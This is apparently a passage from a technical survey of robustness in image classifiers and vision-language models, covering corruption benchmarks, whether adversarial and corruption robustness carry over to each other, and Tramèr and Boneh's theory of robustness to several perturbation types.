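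Patch Gaussian and AugMix were nearly tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. AugMix applies a broader mix of changes, so it is more likely to include something similar to a new corruption.

The new average also depends on a few corruption types. Without two of the ten types, a noise type and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, close to the 57.4% for ordinary training. Five models that do not rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent drop in performance between the benchmarks, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

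Mintun and colleagues conclude that corruption research needs held-out corruption types for testing, just as ordinary machine learning needs held-out images. The four extra corruptions that come with ImageNet-C resemble the main 15, so they do not serve this purpose.

Mintun and colleagues note that two groups reached conflicting conclusions in 2020 about whether robustness to artificial corruptions carries over to real ones. They suggest that both could be right, because the groups used different artificial and real images, and gains should carry over only where the artificial images resemble the real ones.

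Another approach is to make the artificial corruptions more realistic. Kar and colleagues (2022) did this in 3D Common Corruptions by using scene geometry, so that fog, for example, can be thicker around distant objects. The ImageNet version has 12 corruption types, including fog, near and far focus, camera flash, low light, motion blur and video compression, each at five severities. Croce and colleagues added it to their leaderboard in May 2022 to check whether models had overfitted to ImageNet-C, but they still sort the models by ImageNet-C. More realistic images are useful, but benchmark designers still have to decide which corruptions to include and how much weight to give each.

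### Vision-language models in 2026

Recent corruption benchmarks mostly test vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text. They also include more types of corruption than earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues (2025) used 40 in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, and Saxena and colleagues used 49. Forty-two of those 49 have three severity levels, and the other seven, such as turning the image upside down, are either applied or not, which gives 133 settings in total.

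Saxena and colleagues ran their main comparison on nine open-weight models. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, these models scored between 85.3% and 90.7% on clean images. The table shows how many percentage points each family lost on average.

| Corruption | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upsampling, high | 28.7 | 30.6 | 32.1 | 33.5 |
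| Elastic transformation, high | 25.3 | 26.3 | 23.5 | 24.7 |
| Zoom blur, high | 10.9 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Shot noise, high | 5.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
| Pixelation, high | 6.1 | 13.0 | 11.4 | 8.3 |
| Glass blur, low | 7.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| Glass blur, high | 4.1 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 6.1 |

At low severity, accuracy fell by at most one point in 304 of 378 combinations of model and corruption. Even strong JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. The largest losses came from changes that move or resample pixels, such as upsampling. The models answered a little over 40% of the questions correctly with no image, so upsampling removed about two thirds of the accuracy gained from seeing the image. Reasoning at length before answering did not help. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B that does this lost 30.8 points to upsampling, compared with 30.2 for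 the standard version.

A later version of *VLM-RobustBench*, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, and reports the same pattern.

Some of the losses are hard to interpret. Saxena and colleagues define upsampling only by its scale factor, which goes up to 6. Enlarging a picture removes nothing from it, so the models may have seen only part of the enlarged picture or handled its size badly. Turning images upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points on average, inverting the colors by 10.1 and mirroring by 6.9. But if a question asks which object is on the left, mirroring changes the correct answer, and the benchmark keeps the old one. Some answers counted as errors may therefore be correct. Norm-bounded attacks have the same problem when they change an image's true label.

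Glass blur did more harm at low severity than at high severity. It shuffles nearby pixels, and higher severity here means more smoothing, which may partly hide the shuffling. Saxena and colleagues found that the loss did not rise steadily with severity in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, a harder test. They argue that fixed random seeds rule out sampling error. However, they tested only 532 MMMU-Pro questions and counted any reversal, so a single question could produce one.

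MMMU-Pro has a more basic problem as a corruption test. Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of its questions correctly with clean images and 24.4% with no images, and its accuracy was about half a percentage point higher on average with corrupted images than with clean ones. A model that hardly uses the images cannot lose much accuracy when they are corrupted. *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (Sui, Li et al., 2025) makes the related criticism that test samples that barely separate the models dominate current datasets and hide real gaps in robustness.

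Saxena and colleagues also report mCE, but their reference model on MMBench is Gemma-3-12B, which has the lowest clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE of 62.9% is therefore not comparable with ResNeXt-101's 62.2% on ImageNet-C. The mCE also adds little information beyond clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B's clean error divided by Gemma's is 63%, almost exactly its mCE, and the same ratio is within 1.5 points of the mCE for five of the eight other models. Because the mCE averages over 49 corruptions, most of them harmless, it hides the few that lower accuracy by 30 points.

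Evidence on commercial models is weaker. *BRUCE* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) tested seven models on science and mathematics questions with blurred, low-contrast, cropped and rotated images. Average accuracy on ScienceQA chemistry questions was a few points lower under these changes for most models, but 15 points lower for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model | Clean | Corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% |
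| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% |

These figures need caution. Most of the clean scores are consistent with a test of only 94 questions, so a drop of five points would be about five questions. On a second chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% with clean images but 13.6% after Rehman and Shafique cut away parts of them. They repeated the clean test, got the same result, and do not settle on a cause. Removing parts of the images is unlikely to help a model that much, so the cause may be the format of its answers or the way the software read them. The same fault could affect its other scores. Neither benchmark includes the flagship models of late 2026.

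### Are the corruptions still unseen?

ImageNet-C was meant to test models on corruptions absent from their training data. Researchers could plausibly meet this condition when they trained on ImageNet alone and could list every change they made to the images. But developers train vision-language models on huge collections of web images, which include many blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed photographs. Outside researchers usually cannot check a model's training data for these corruptions.

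A model may need only a few training examples of a corruption to learn to handle it. In Mintun and colleagues' experiment, including impulse noise in a tiny share of training images kept the error on impulse noise low. A model trained on web photographs may have learned to handle fog in the same way, even if only a small fraction of them are foggy. Good accuracy on foggy images is still useful for work in fog, but it is weak evidence that the model would handle a corruption absent from its training data.

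The 2026 results fit this explanation only in part. JPEG compression is very common on the web and does almost no harm, while glass blur, which shuffles pixels, is rare and does harm even at low severity. But resized images are also common on the web, and upsampling did the most damage. Saxena and colleagues instead suspect, but did not test, that the architecture is responsible, because most of these models cut an image into small patches before processing it, and moving or stretching pixels disturbs the structure inside each patch. Training the same architecture with and without a given corruption, as Laugros and colleagues did with small networks, could separate the two explanations, but it would be very expensive for a large vision-language model.

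## Does robustness to attacks carry over to corruptions, and the reverse?

Theory gives a good reason to expect robustness to attacks and robustness to Gaussian noise to go together. For other corruptions the reason is much weaker, and the measurements are mixed. If robustness to attacks and to corruptions always went together, the corruption test alone would be enough, and it takes less computation. It only requires running a classifier on a fixed set of images, whereas AutoAttack took Croce and colleagues 11.8 hours on one GPU for a single CIFAR-10 network.

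### From errors under noise to errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts with a linear classifier, which computes a score w·x + b from an image x and picks one of two classes by the sign of the score. If the weights are scaled so that ‖w‖_2 = 1, a positive score for a correctly classified image equals d, the l_2 distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes.

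Gaussian noise η adds an independent random number to each of the image's n values, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The score changes by

w·η = w_1η_1 + w_2η_2 + … + w_nη_n.

This sum is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance σ²(w_1² + … + w_n²) = σ². The classifier makes an error when the noise lowers the score by more than d, so its error rate μ under noise is

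μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The error rate under noise fixes the distance to the nearest error exactly.

For example, with σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. The typical l_2 size of the noise is σ√n, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change about 1/24 the size of the random noise, which causes one only 1% of the time. The attacker needs a smaller change because all of it goes in the direction of w, the only direction that matters, while random noise spreads over 3,072 directions.

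The formula also suggests that training against attacks should help a lot with noise, but training on noise should help only a little with attacks. Reducing the noise error from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance to the nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.37. Doubling that distance from its original value, to 0.47, would reduce the noise error to about two in a million.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely they follow the formula for linear models. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network's error rate was 1% and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. For ordinary, noise-trained and adversarially trained networks alike, most images were near the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it the most, with errors further away than predicted. The prediction can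 also be far off for individual images. For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a misclassification as a miniature poodle at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189, but an attack that accepted any wrong label succeeded at 0.024.

A second result needs no assumption about the classifier. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier has an error rate of μ (below one half) on noisy copies of an image, at least half of those copies are within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same distance as before, but here it is an upper limit and is measured from the noisy copies instead of the clean image. A classifier with many errors under noise therefore cannot be robust around noisy images, but having few errors does not guarantee that it is.

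Testing under noise can therefore reveal a bad defense, but good accuracy under noise doesn't prove that a defense works. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses that had turned out to rely on gradient masking, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. At least one effective defense also fails this test: Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network resists small attacks but does no better than an ordinary network under noise. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network being highly nonlinear, which fits the threshold filter in its first layer.

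### Why fog is different

The derivation relies on the fact that, for Gaussian noise η, w·η has the same distribution whichever way w points, so only the distance d matters. Fog brightens and flattens large areas of an image. If fog adds c to the image, the linear classifier fails when w·c is below −d, so failure depends on the direction of w as well as on d. Adversarial training changes both. It can double the distance to the boundary and still make the classifier do worse in fog, if it also turns w toward the broad patterns that fog disturbs.

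Real networks seem to behave like this. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network did better than an ordinary one on the corruption benchmark overall, and especially on blur. On the most severe contrast corruption, however, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network.

### Gains and losses that cancel

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) concludes that they are. The study trained small ResNets to classify ImageNet photographs as birds, dogs, insects, primates or fish. One network was trained normally, one on ten common perturbations, and four on images from four different attacks, with l_inf budgets that varied at random between about 1/255 and 13/255. The robustness score is accuracy on perturbed images divided by clean accuracy, so 1 means no loss.

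| Perturbation | Ordinary network | Four adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91 to 0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91 to 0.94 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.86 to 0.88 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.73 to 0.78 |
| Color | 0.72 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.85 | 0.84 to 0.85 |

The mean hardly changes because the large effects in individual rows go in opposite directions and cancel. Laugros and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent, but the mean depends on which corruptions are included. With more kinds of noise and blur, as in ImageNet-C, the same networks would have shown a benefit, and with more changes of lighting they would have shown harm.

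The result is clearer for whether robustness to corruptions carries over to attacks. Training on all ten perturbations raised the mean score from 0.85 to 0.97, but did almost nothing against attackers with full knowledge of the network. Under PGD the score was 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network. Ford and colleagues, however, found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improves robustness to small attacks. The two results are compatible if the gain in distance is as small as the linear formula suggests, because most of the attack budgets in the later test would be too large to reveal it.

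### The frequency explanation

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for why robustness improves on some corruptions and worsens on others. The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise affects all frequencies equally, so a larger share of it is high-frequency than in a photograph. Blur mainly removes high frequencies, while fog and loss of contrast mainly change low ones.

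Yin and colleagues added one wave pattern at a time, with an l_2 size of 4, to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained one was much less sensitive to high frequencies but somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. With random noise of size 8 confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to make a network ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns, which helps against high-frequency corruptions but can hurt against low-frequency ones.

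Their measurements on CIFAR-10-C show the same split. The last two columns below give each network's drop from its own clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Loss, ordinary | Loss, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 87.3% | | |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 39.5 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.6% | 11.7 | 3.7 |
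| Contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9% | 87.1% | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 6.3 | 14.6 |
| Average of 15 types | 77.3% | 81.0% | 19.0 | 6.3 |

Whether adversarial training helped depends on how one accounts for the clean accuracy it lost. It raised average accuracy by almost four points. With the ordinary network as the reference, however, its mCE was worse, at 108 against 100, because errors in fog nearly tripled from a low base. Measured by the loss from clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network did better on 14 of the 15 corruption types, all except fog. Much of the apparent harm on contrast and brightness is the nine points it had already lost on clean images. A network with lower clean accuracy also has less to lose, so the last two columns make it look somewhat better than it is. Lower clean accuracy does not explain the fog result or the 30-point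 gap that Ford and colleagues found on severe contrast changes.

The frequency explanation works better for high frequencies than for low ones. Yin and colleagues trained a network on "fog noise", low-frequency random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. If the explanation were complete, this should have protected the network against fog, but accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, since low frequencies contain most of what a photograph shows. Real fog also has a structure that noise with the same frequencies lacks.

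Robustness to corruptions may not carry over to attacks. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, filtering out the highest frequencies before classification gave an average accuracy of 83.0% on the corrupted images, two percentage points more than adversarial training. They expect such filters to fail against attacks, because an attacker can look for errors in the frequencies that remain.

### The training budget matters

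Most researchers who tested adversarially trained networks on corruptions took published networks, which their makers had trained at the standard budgets. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, varied the budget instead. They trained the same 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a range of l_inf budgets:

| Training budget | Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C |
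|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| 1/255 | 82.7% |
| 8/255 | 73.8% |

Adversarial training with a small budget raised accuracy on corrupted images by eight points, while the standard budget lowered it by almost a point. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to clean accuracy. Training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.3%, but at larger budgets the loss outweighs the added stability. Differences in budget probably explain part of the earlier disagreement over whether adversarial training helps. Architecture matters too, as Yin and colleagues' larger network still came out ahead on average accuracy.

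Training with l_2 perturbations did slightly better still, at 83.4%, with a budget of 0.1. The corruptions are about ten times that size in l_2. Robustness to attacks does not extend nearly as far beyond the training budget, so a network trained at 1/255 should offer little protection against an attacker with 8/255. A network trained with the best budget for corruptions would therefore do badly on the usual leaderboard.

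Kireev and colleagues also explain why tiny worst-case perturbations can work better than random noise in training. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all Gaussian noise of a given σ has almost the same l_2 size, about 2.8 for σ = 0.05. A network trained only on images with this noise sees points in a thin shell around each original image, and almost none closer to it. One such network had its lowest loss near the noise level used in training and a higher loss on weaker noise. Adding clean images to the training fixed this and raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 80.5% to 85.0%. That is higher than adversarial training achieved, but the comparison favors training with noise because the test corruptions include noise.

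The benefit is limited, and accuracy on fog and contrast still fell under every method in this comparison. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, l_inf training raised corruption accuracy from 47.5% to 47.7% and l_2 training raised it to 48.4%, gains small enough that they may be partly chance. The best version of AugMix, which involves no attack, reached 88.6% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding a form of adversarial training that perturbs the network's internal features raised this to 89.6%. For corruptions alone, augmentation is probably the better starting point, with adversarial training as an extra.

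### What large comparisons can separate

Croce and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 models in their public collection on three shifted datasets: a newly collected test set in the style of CIFAR-10, similar photographs from another source, and CIFAR-10-C. Models with higher robust accuracy were also more accurate on the shifted data, and models trained for l_2 robustness did particularly well on the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. But as Croce and colleagues note, higher robust accuracy often came with higher clean accuracy. Better architectures and more training data can raise accuracy on clean, attacked and shifted images together. The correlation across published models therefore does not show that making a given model more robust to attacks would make it more accurate on corrupted images.

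To separate such causes, one has to change one thing at a time. Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ART*, did this on ImageNet. They trained 49 architectures with settings as similar as possible, then switched individual training techniques on and off for a few of them. The architectures included convolutional networks such as ResNet, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers (ViTs), which cut it into patches and compare the patches with each other. Their main results for the two kinds of robustness were:

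| Change | Robustness to attacks | Robustness on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model of the same family | Usually up | Usually up |
| Adversarial training, convolutional networks | Up | Down |
| Adversarial training, ViTs and MLP-Mixers | Up | Up |
| Data augmentation (Mixup, AugMix) | Usually down | Usually up |
| Pretraining on a larger dataset | Down | Up |
| ViT instead of a convolutional network | Up | Down |

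(MLP-Mixers are another type of network that works on patches.)

Robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions rise together when only model size changes, except in some small architectures. This relationship does not hold across training techniques. Augmentation and pretraining, two of the most effective ways to improve robustness to corruptions, tend to make models easier to attack. Whether the two correlate positively in a collection of models therefore depends on what the models have in common. The correlation should be strong if the models are all adversarially trained and differ mainly in size and data, but it could disappear or reverse if the collection also contains models trained with AugMix.

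The difference between architectures partly reflects their clean accuracy. With the shared settings, a mid-sized ViT reached 66.7% clean accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 76.3%. Their ImageNet-C robustness, which Tang and colleagues define as 100% minus mCE, was 30.0% and 41.4% respectively. With settings better suited to ViTs, the same ViT architecture reached 75.1% on clean images and 41.5% on ImageNet-C, so the apparent advantage of convolutional networks on corruptions disappeared once clean accuracy was similar.

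Tang and colleagues trained that improved ViT with a tiny l_inf budget of 0.5/255 and half adversarial training, which presumably perturbs only half of the training images. ImageNet-C robustness rose from 41.5% to 48.5% while clean accuracy fell from 75.1% to 74.7%, so clean accuracy does not explain the gain. Robustness to the strongest attacks in the benchmark stayed at practically zero. This agrees with Kireev and colleagues, who found that a small budget can help considerably with corruptions without making a model robust to attacks at the usual budgets. Convolutional networks may have done worse on ImageNet-C because adversarial training reduced their clean accuracy so much. ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 57.8% under full adversarial training, while the ViT with the shared settings lost only about six points.

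*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a more controlled test with ViTs on CIFAR-10. The researchers forced all information through a bottleneck and narrowed it step by step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as clean accuracy fell, while robustness to attacks was low throughout. They take this as evidence that corruption accuracy depends on a network's capacity and that weakness to attacks does not. The evidence for the first claim is convincing, but the evidence for the second is weaker because robustness to attacks was already so low that it had little room to fall.

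### CLIP and the models built on it

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers trained on a single labeled dataset. Recent work has moved to CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions, and to vision-language models that use a CLIP-type encoder to process images. For these models too, whether one kind of robustness carries over to the other seems to depend on how the adversarial training was done.

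*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) found that robust versions of CLIP usually did worse than ordinary CLIP on natural variations of images, in classification, segmentation and question answering. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), however, reports good results on common corruptions for language models with large, adversarially trained image encoders. In tests of captioning and two kinds of question answering at five severities, these encoders lost less performance than other robust encoders on every type of corruption.

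These findings do not contradict each other. The second compares robust encoders only with each other, so it suggests that they differ a lot but does not show that adversarial training beats ordinary training. One likely reason for the differences is when the adversarial training takes place. According to *Double Visual Defense* (2025), earlier attempts to make CLIP robust added a short round of adversarial training on ImageNet at the end. ImageNet is far narrower than the web images CLIP learned from, so this may erase some of CLIP's ability to handle unusual images. The same paper instead used adversarial images from the start of pretraining, and reports much better robustness with CLIP's general abilities largely intact. A direct test would train the same encoder on the same web data with and without attacks, then compare the two on corruptions.

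### Robust models and human categories

People handle both small perturbations and fog well, so a classifier robust to attacks might also cope with corruptions if it had learned to see categories as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether robust classifiers see categories this way in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four of the better robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained at an l_inf budget of 4/255. For each pair, they used an image generator to search for pictures that the two classifiers confidently put in different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such images and asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each image.

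Each person's choice matched the majority answer of the other nine at least 85% of the time. On images designed to expose their weaknesses, the classifiers agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would.

The 50% average is partly a result of the design. The two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one disagrees with the other, and the average over all four must be 50%. The more informative result is that no classifier stood out. If one had drawn its categories as people do, people would have agreed with it in nearly all its comparisons, and Reznik and colleagues calculated that it would have scored about 86%.

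A second test avoids this problem by using seventeen other robust classifiers that played no part in making the images. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people noticeably more often.

The images were neither corrupted photographs nor small perturbations of real ones, so the study does not measure whether robustness to attacks carries over to fog or blur. It does show that robustness inside the norm ball determines little about how a classifier behaves outside it. Adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers in a small region around each training image, but gives no direct guidance about where the boundaries between categories should lie. The study included no ordinary classifiers for comparison, so it does not show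 that adversarial training is useless for matching human judgment. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to side with a robust classifier over an ordinary one when the two disagreed about an image.

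## Unions and compositions of perturbation types

Adversarial training mostly protects a network against the perturbation type used in training, but an attacker can switch to another type or combine several. Researchers have therefore tried to train single networks that resist several types, and have had to decide how to score these networks.

### Average, union and mixed error

"Robust to several types" can mean three different things. Tramèr and Boneh define each of them with the error rate R(S), which is 1 minus the robust accuracy under the perturbation set S. For n types with sets S_1, …, S_n:

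- Average error is the mean of the separate error rates, (R(S_1) + … + R(S_n)) / n.
- Union error is R(S_1 ∪ … ∪ S_n), the error rate against an attacker who picks the most damaging type for each image.
- Mixed error is the error rate against an attacker who may also combine types on the same image, for instance a slight rotation with faint noise on top.

Union accuracy is 100% minus the union error. It can be lower than the accuracy under every single type, as in this example with four images:

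| | l_inf noise | l_1 noise | Rotation | Worst of the three | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | right | right | right | right | wrong |
| Image 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Image 3 | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| Image 4 | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

The average accuracy over the three types is 75%, but the union accuracy is only 25% because each type causes the model to misclassify a different image. If all three caused an error on the same image, the union accuracy would also be 75%. The model classifies image 1 correctly under each type separately and misclassifies it only when the attacker combines them.

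Average and union accuracy can differ greatly on real networks. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network only on l_2 perturbations. Its accuracy was 71.8% under l_2 attacks, 68.0% under l_1 attacks and 0.4% under l_inf attacks, for an average accuracy of 46.7% and a union accuracy of 0.4%. They consider the union more natural for security, since an attacker would use l_inf noise, and the average more useful for studying trade-offs between types. The average also depends more on which types the benchmark includes, because adding an easy type raises it, while adding a type can never raise union accuracy.

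### Data on which no classifier can resist both l_1 and l_inf

Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data, no classifier can resist two perturbation types at once, even though resisting either one alone is easy. Their data model, which comes from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues, has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers:

- a strong feature x_0, which equals y with probability p_0 (say 95%) and −y otherwise;
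- d weak features x_1, …, x_d, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

With α = 2 and d = 10,000, for example, η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

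A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time. An l_inf attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.04 cannot change the sign of this feature, which is 1 or −1, but an l_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can turn 1 into −1. A classifier that uses only the sum of the weak features is instead vulnerable to the l_inf attacker. The sum is typically around 200, and the l_inf attacker can move it by 400, enough to turn 200 into −200, while the l_1 attacker can move it by at most 2.

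Their Theorem 1 shows that no cleverer classifier escapes this problem. With an l_inf budget of 2η and an l_1 budget of 2, every classifier has an average error of at least 1/2. A program that always answers +1 does equally well. The proof compares what the two attackers can do to the two classes:

1. Take inputs with the label +1 and let the l_1 attacker replace x_0 with −x_0, a change of size 2. The strong feature now looks like that of a −1 input, while the weak features still look like those of a +1 input.
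2. Take inputs with the label −1 and let the l_inf attacker add 2η to every weak feature, which moves their mean from −η to +η. The strong feature still looks like that of a −1 input, and the weak features now look like those of a +1 input.
3. The two sets of attacked inputs have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier must answer +1 on the same share q of both. It is right on a share q of the attacked +1 inputs and on a share 1 − q of the attacked −1 inputs. These two accuracies add up to 1.
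4. The same argument works with the labels swapped, so the other two accuracies also add up to 1.
5. The accuracy under each attack is the mean of its accuracies on the two labels. The l_1 accuracy and the l_inf accuracy therefore add up to 1, and their average is 1/2.

A stronger attack within the same budgets could only lower the accuracy, so 1/2 is a lower bound on the average error and also on the union error, which is never smaller than the average.

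Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. They prove a slightly weaker result for l_inf noise and small shifts or rotations, which they model as moving the strong feature to one of N positions. The average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. With N = 49, which corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, one classifier can have under 10% error against the noise and another under 10% against the shifts, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

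### Why real images may be different

Tramèr and Boneh note that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so they may not show that the same limits apply in practice. In their model, one attacker or the other can completely falsify each feature, and the budgets are just large enough to make one class look like the other. A real image may contain features, such as the overall shape of a frog, that neither attacker can falsify within the usual budgets.

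The proof's argument applies to CIFAR-10 only if the two attackers can turn many pairs of different images, say a frog and a truck, into the same picture. With budgets of 8/255 for l_inf and 12 for l_1, the two photographs would have to match to within 8/255 almost everywhere, and any larger differences could add up to only 12 across 3,072 values. Photographs of different things hardly ever match that closely, so if networks trade one kind of robustness for another on CIFAR-10, the cause is more likely to be how they learn than a strict impossibility of having both.

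Tramèr and Boneh suspect that current networks learn superficial statistics of the data that share some properties with the simple distributions in their theorem. If so, the theorem describes the features these networks happen to use, and better features could remove the conflict.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To test whether real networks show a trade-off, Tramèr and Boneh trained networks on several perturbation types in two ways. The "max" strategy computes one perturbation of each type for every training image and trains only on the one with the highest loss. The "average" strategy trains on all of them. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with budgets of 4/255 for l_inf and 2000/255 for l_1.

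| Training | l_inf | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf only | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| l_1 only | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Both, average | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Both, max | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

If there were no trade-off, one network could match the best specialist in each norm, and its union accuracy could be as high as 66.2%. The max strategy fell about five points short of that, so the trade-off is real but much milder than in the theorem, where accuracy falls to chance level.

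The failures also overlapped a lot. If the two attacks had broken images independently, the network trained with the max strategy would have had a union accuracy of 0.657 × 0.625, or 41%, instead of 61.1%. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that most images are robust either to every perturbation type or to none, and suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly.

Both networks trained on two perturbation types reached 100% accuracy on the training images. If this includes the perturbed training images, as Tramèr and Boneh's remarks about generalization imply, the networks could resist both attacks on those images. This robustness did not generalize to new images, which again suggests a learning problem.

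The results on MNIST were much worse. Here the budgets were 0.3 for l_inf, 10 for l_1 and 2 for l_2.

| Training | l_inf | l_1 | l_2 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf only | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| l_1 only | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| l_2 only | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

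The specialists' accuracies suggest that a union accuracy of 71.8% should be possible, but the best network reached 52.4%. Gradient masking explains part of the gap. Networks trained on l_inf noise learn to ignore MNIST pixel values below a threshold of about 0.3. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but black pixels have a gradient of zero, so a gradient-based attack cannot identify which ones to change. The l_inf specialist kept 78.1% accuracy under l_2 PGD but only 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, which uses the network's predictions instead of gradients.

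The networks trained on all three norms learned similar thresholds. They were trained against gradient-based attacks, so blocking those attacks lowered the training loss without making the networks robust. The MNIST result is therefore partly due to a failure of the training method.

Combining l_inf noise with rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels worked better. The max strategy reached a union accuracy of 65.7% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on MNIST, where the specialist models' results suggest 91.4% is possible.

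### Mixing types on one image

A threat model that lets an attacker mix perturbation types must limit how much of each is allowed. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split one budget between two types. The attacker picks a share β between 0 and 1, multiplies the first type's budget by β and the second's by 1 − β, and adds together one perturbation of each type within these reduced budgets. Choosing β = 0 or β = 1 gives a single type, so mixed error is never lower than union error.

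Mixing two norms in this way adds nothing against a linear classifier. Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 2.5 and makes an error when the score drops below zero. The worst l_inf change within the budget lowers the score by 2, and the worst l_1 change lowers it by 1.6. For a linear score, the effect of a change is proportional to its size and the effects of two changes add up. The mixed attack can lower the score by at most

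2β + 1.6(1 − β),

which is a weighted average of 2 and 1.6 and so never exceeds 2. Using only l_inf noise is at least as good as any mixture. The argument requires the attacker to split the budget. An attacker who could use both budgets in full would lower the score by 3.6 and cause an error.

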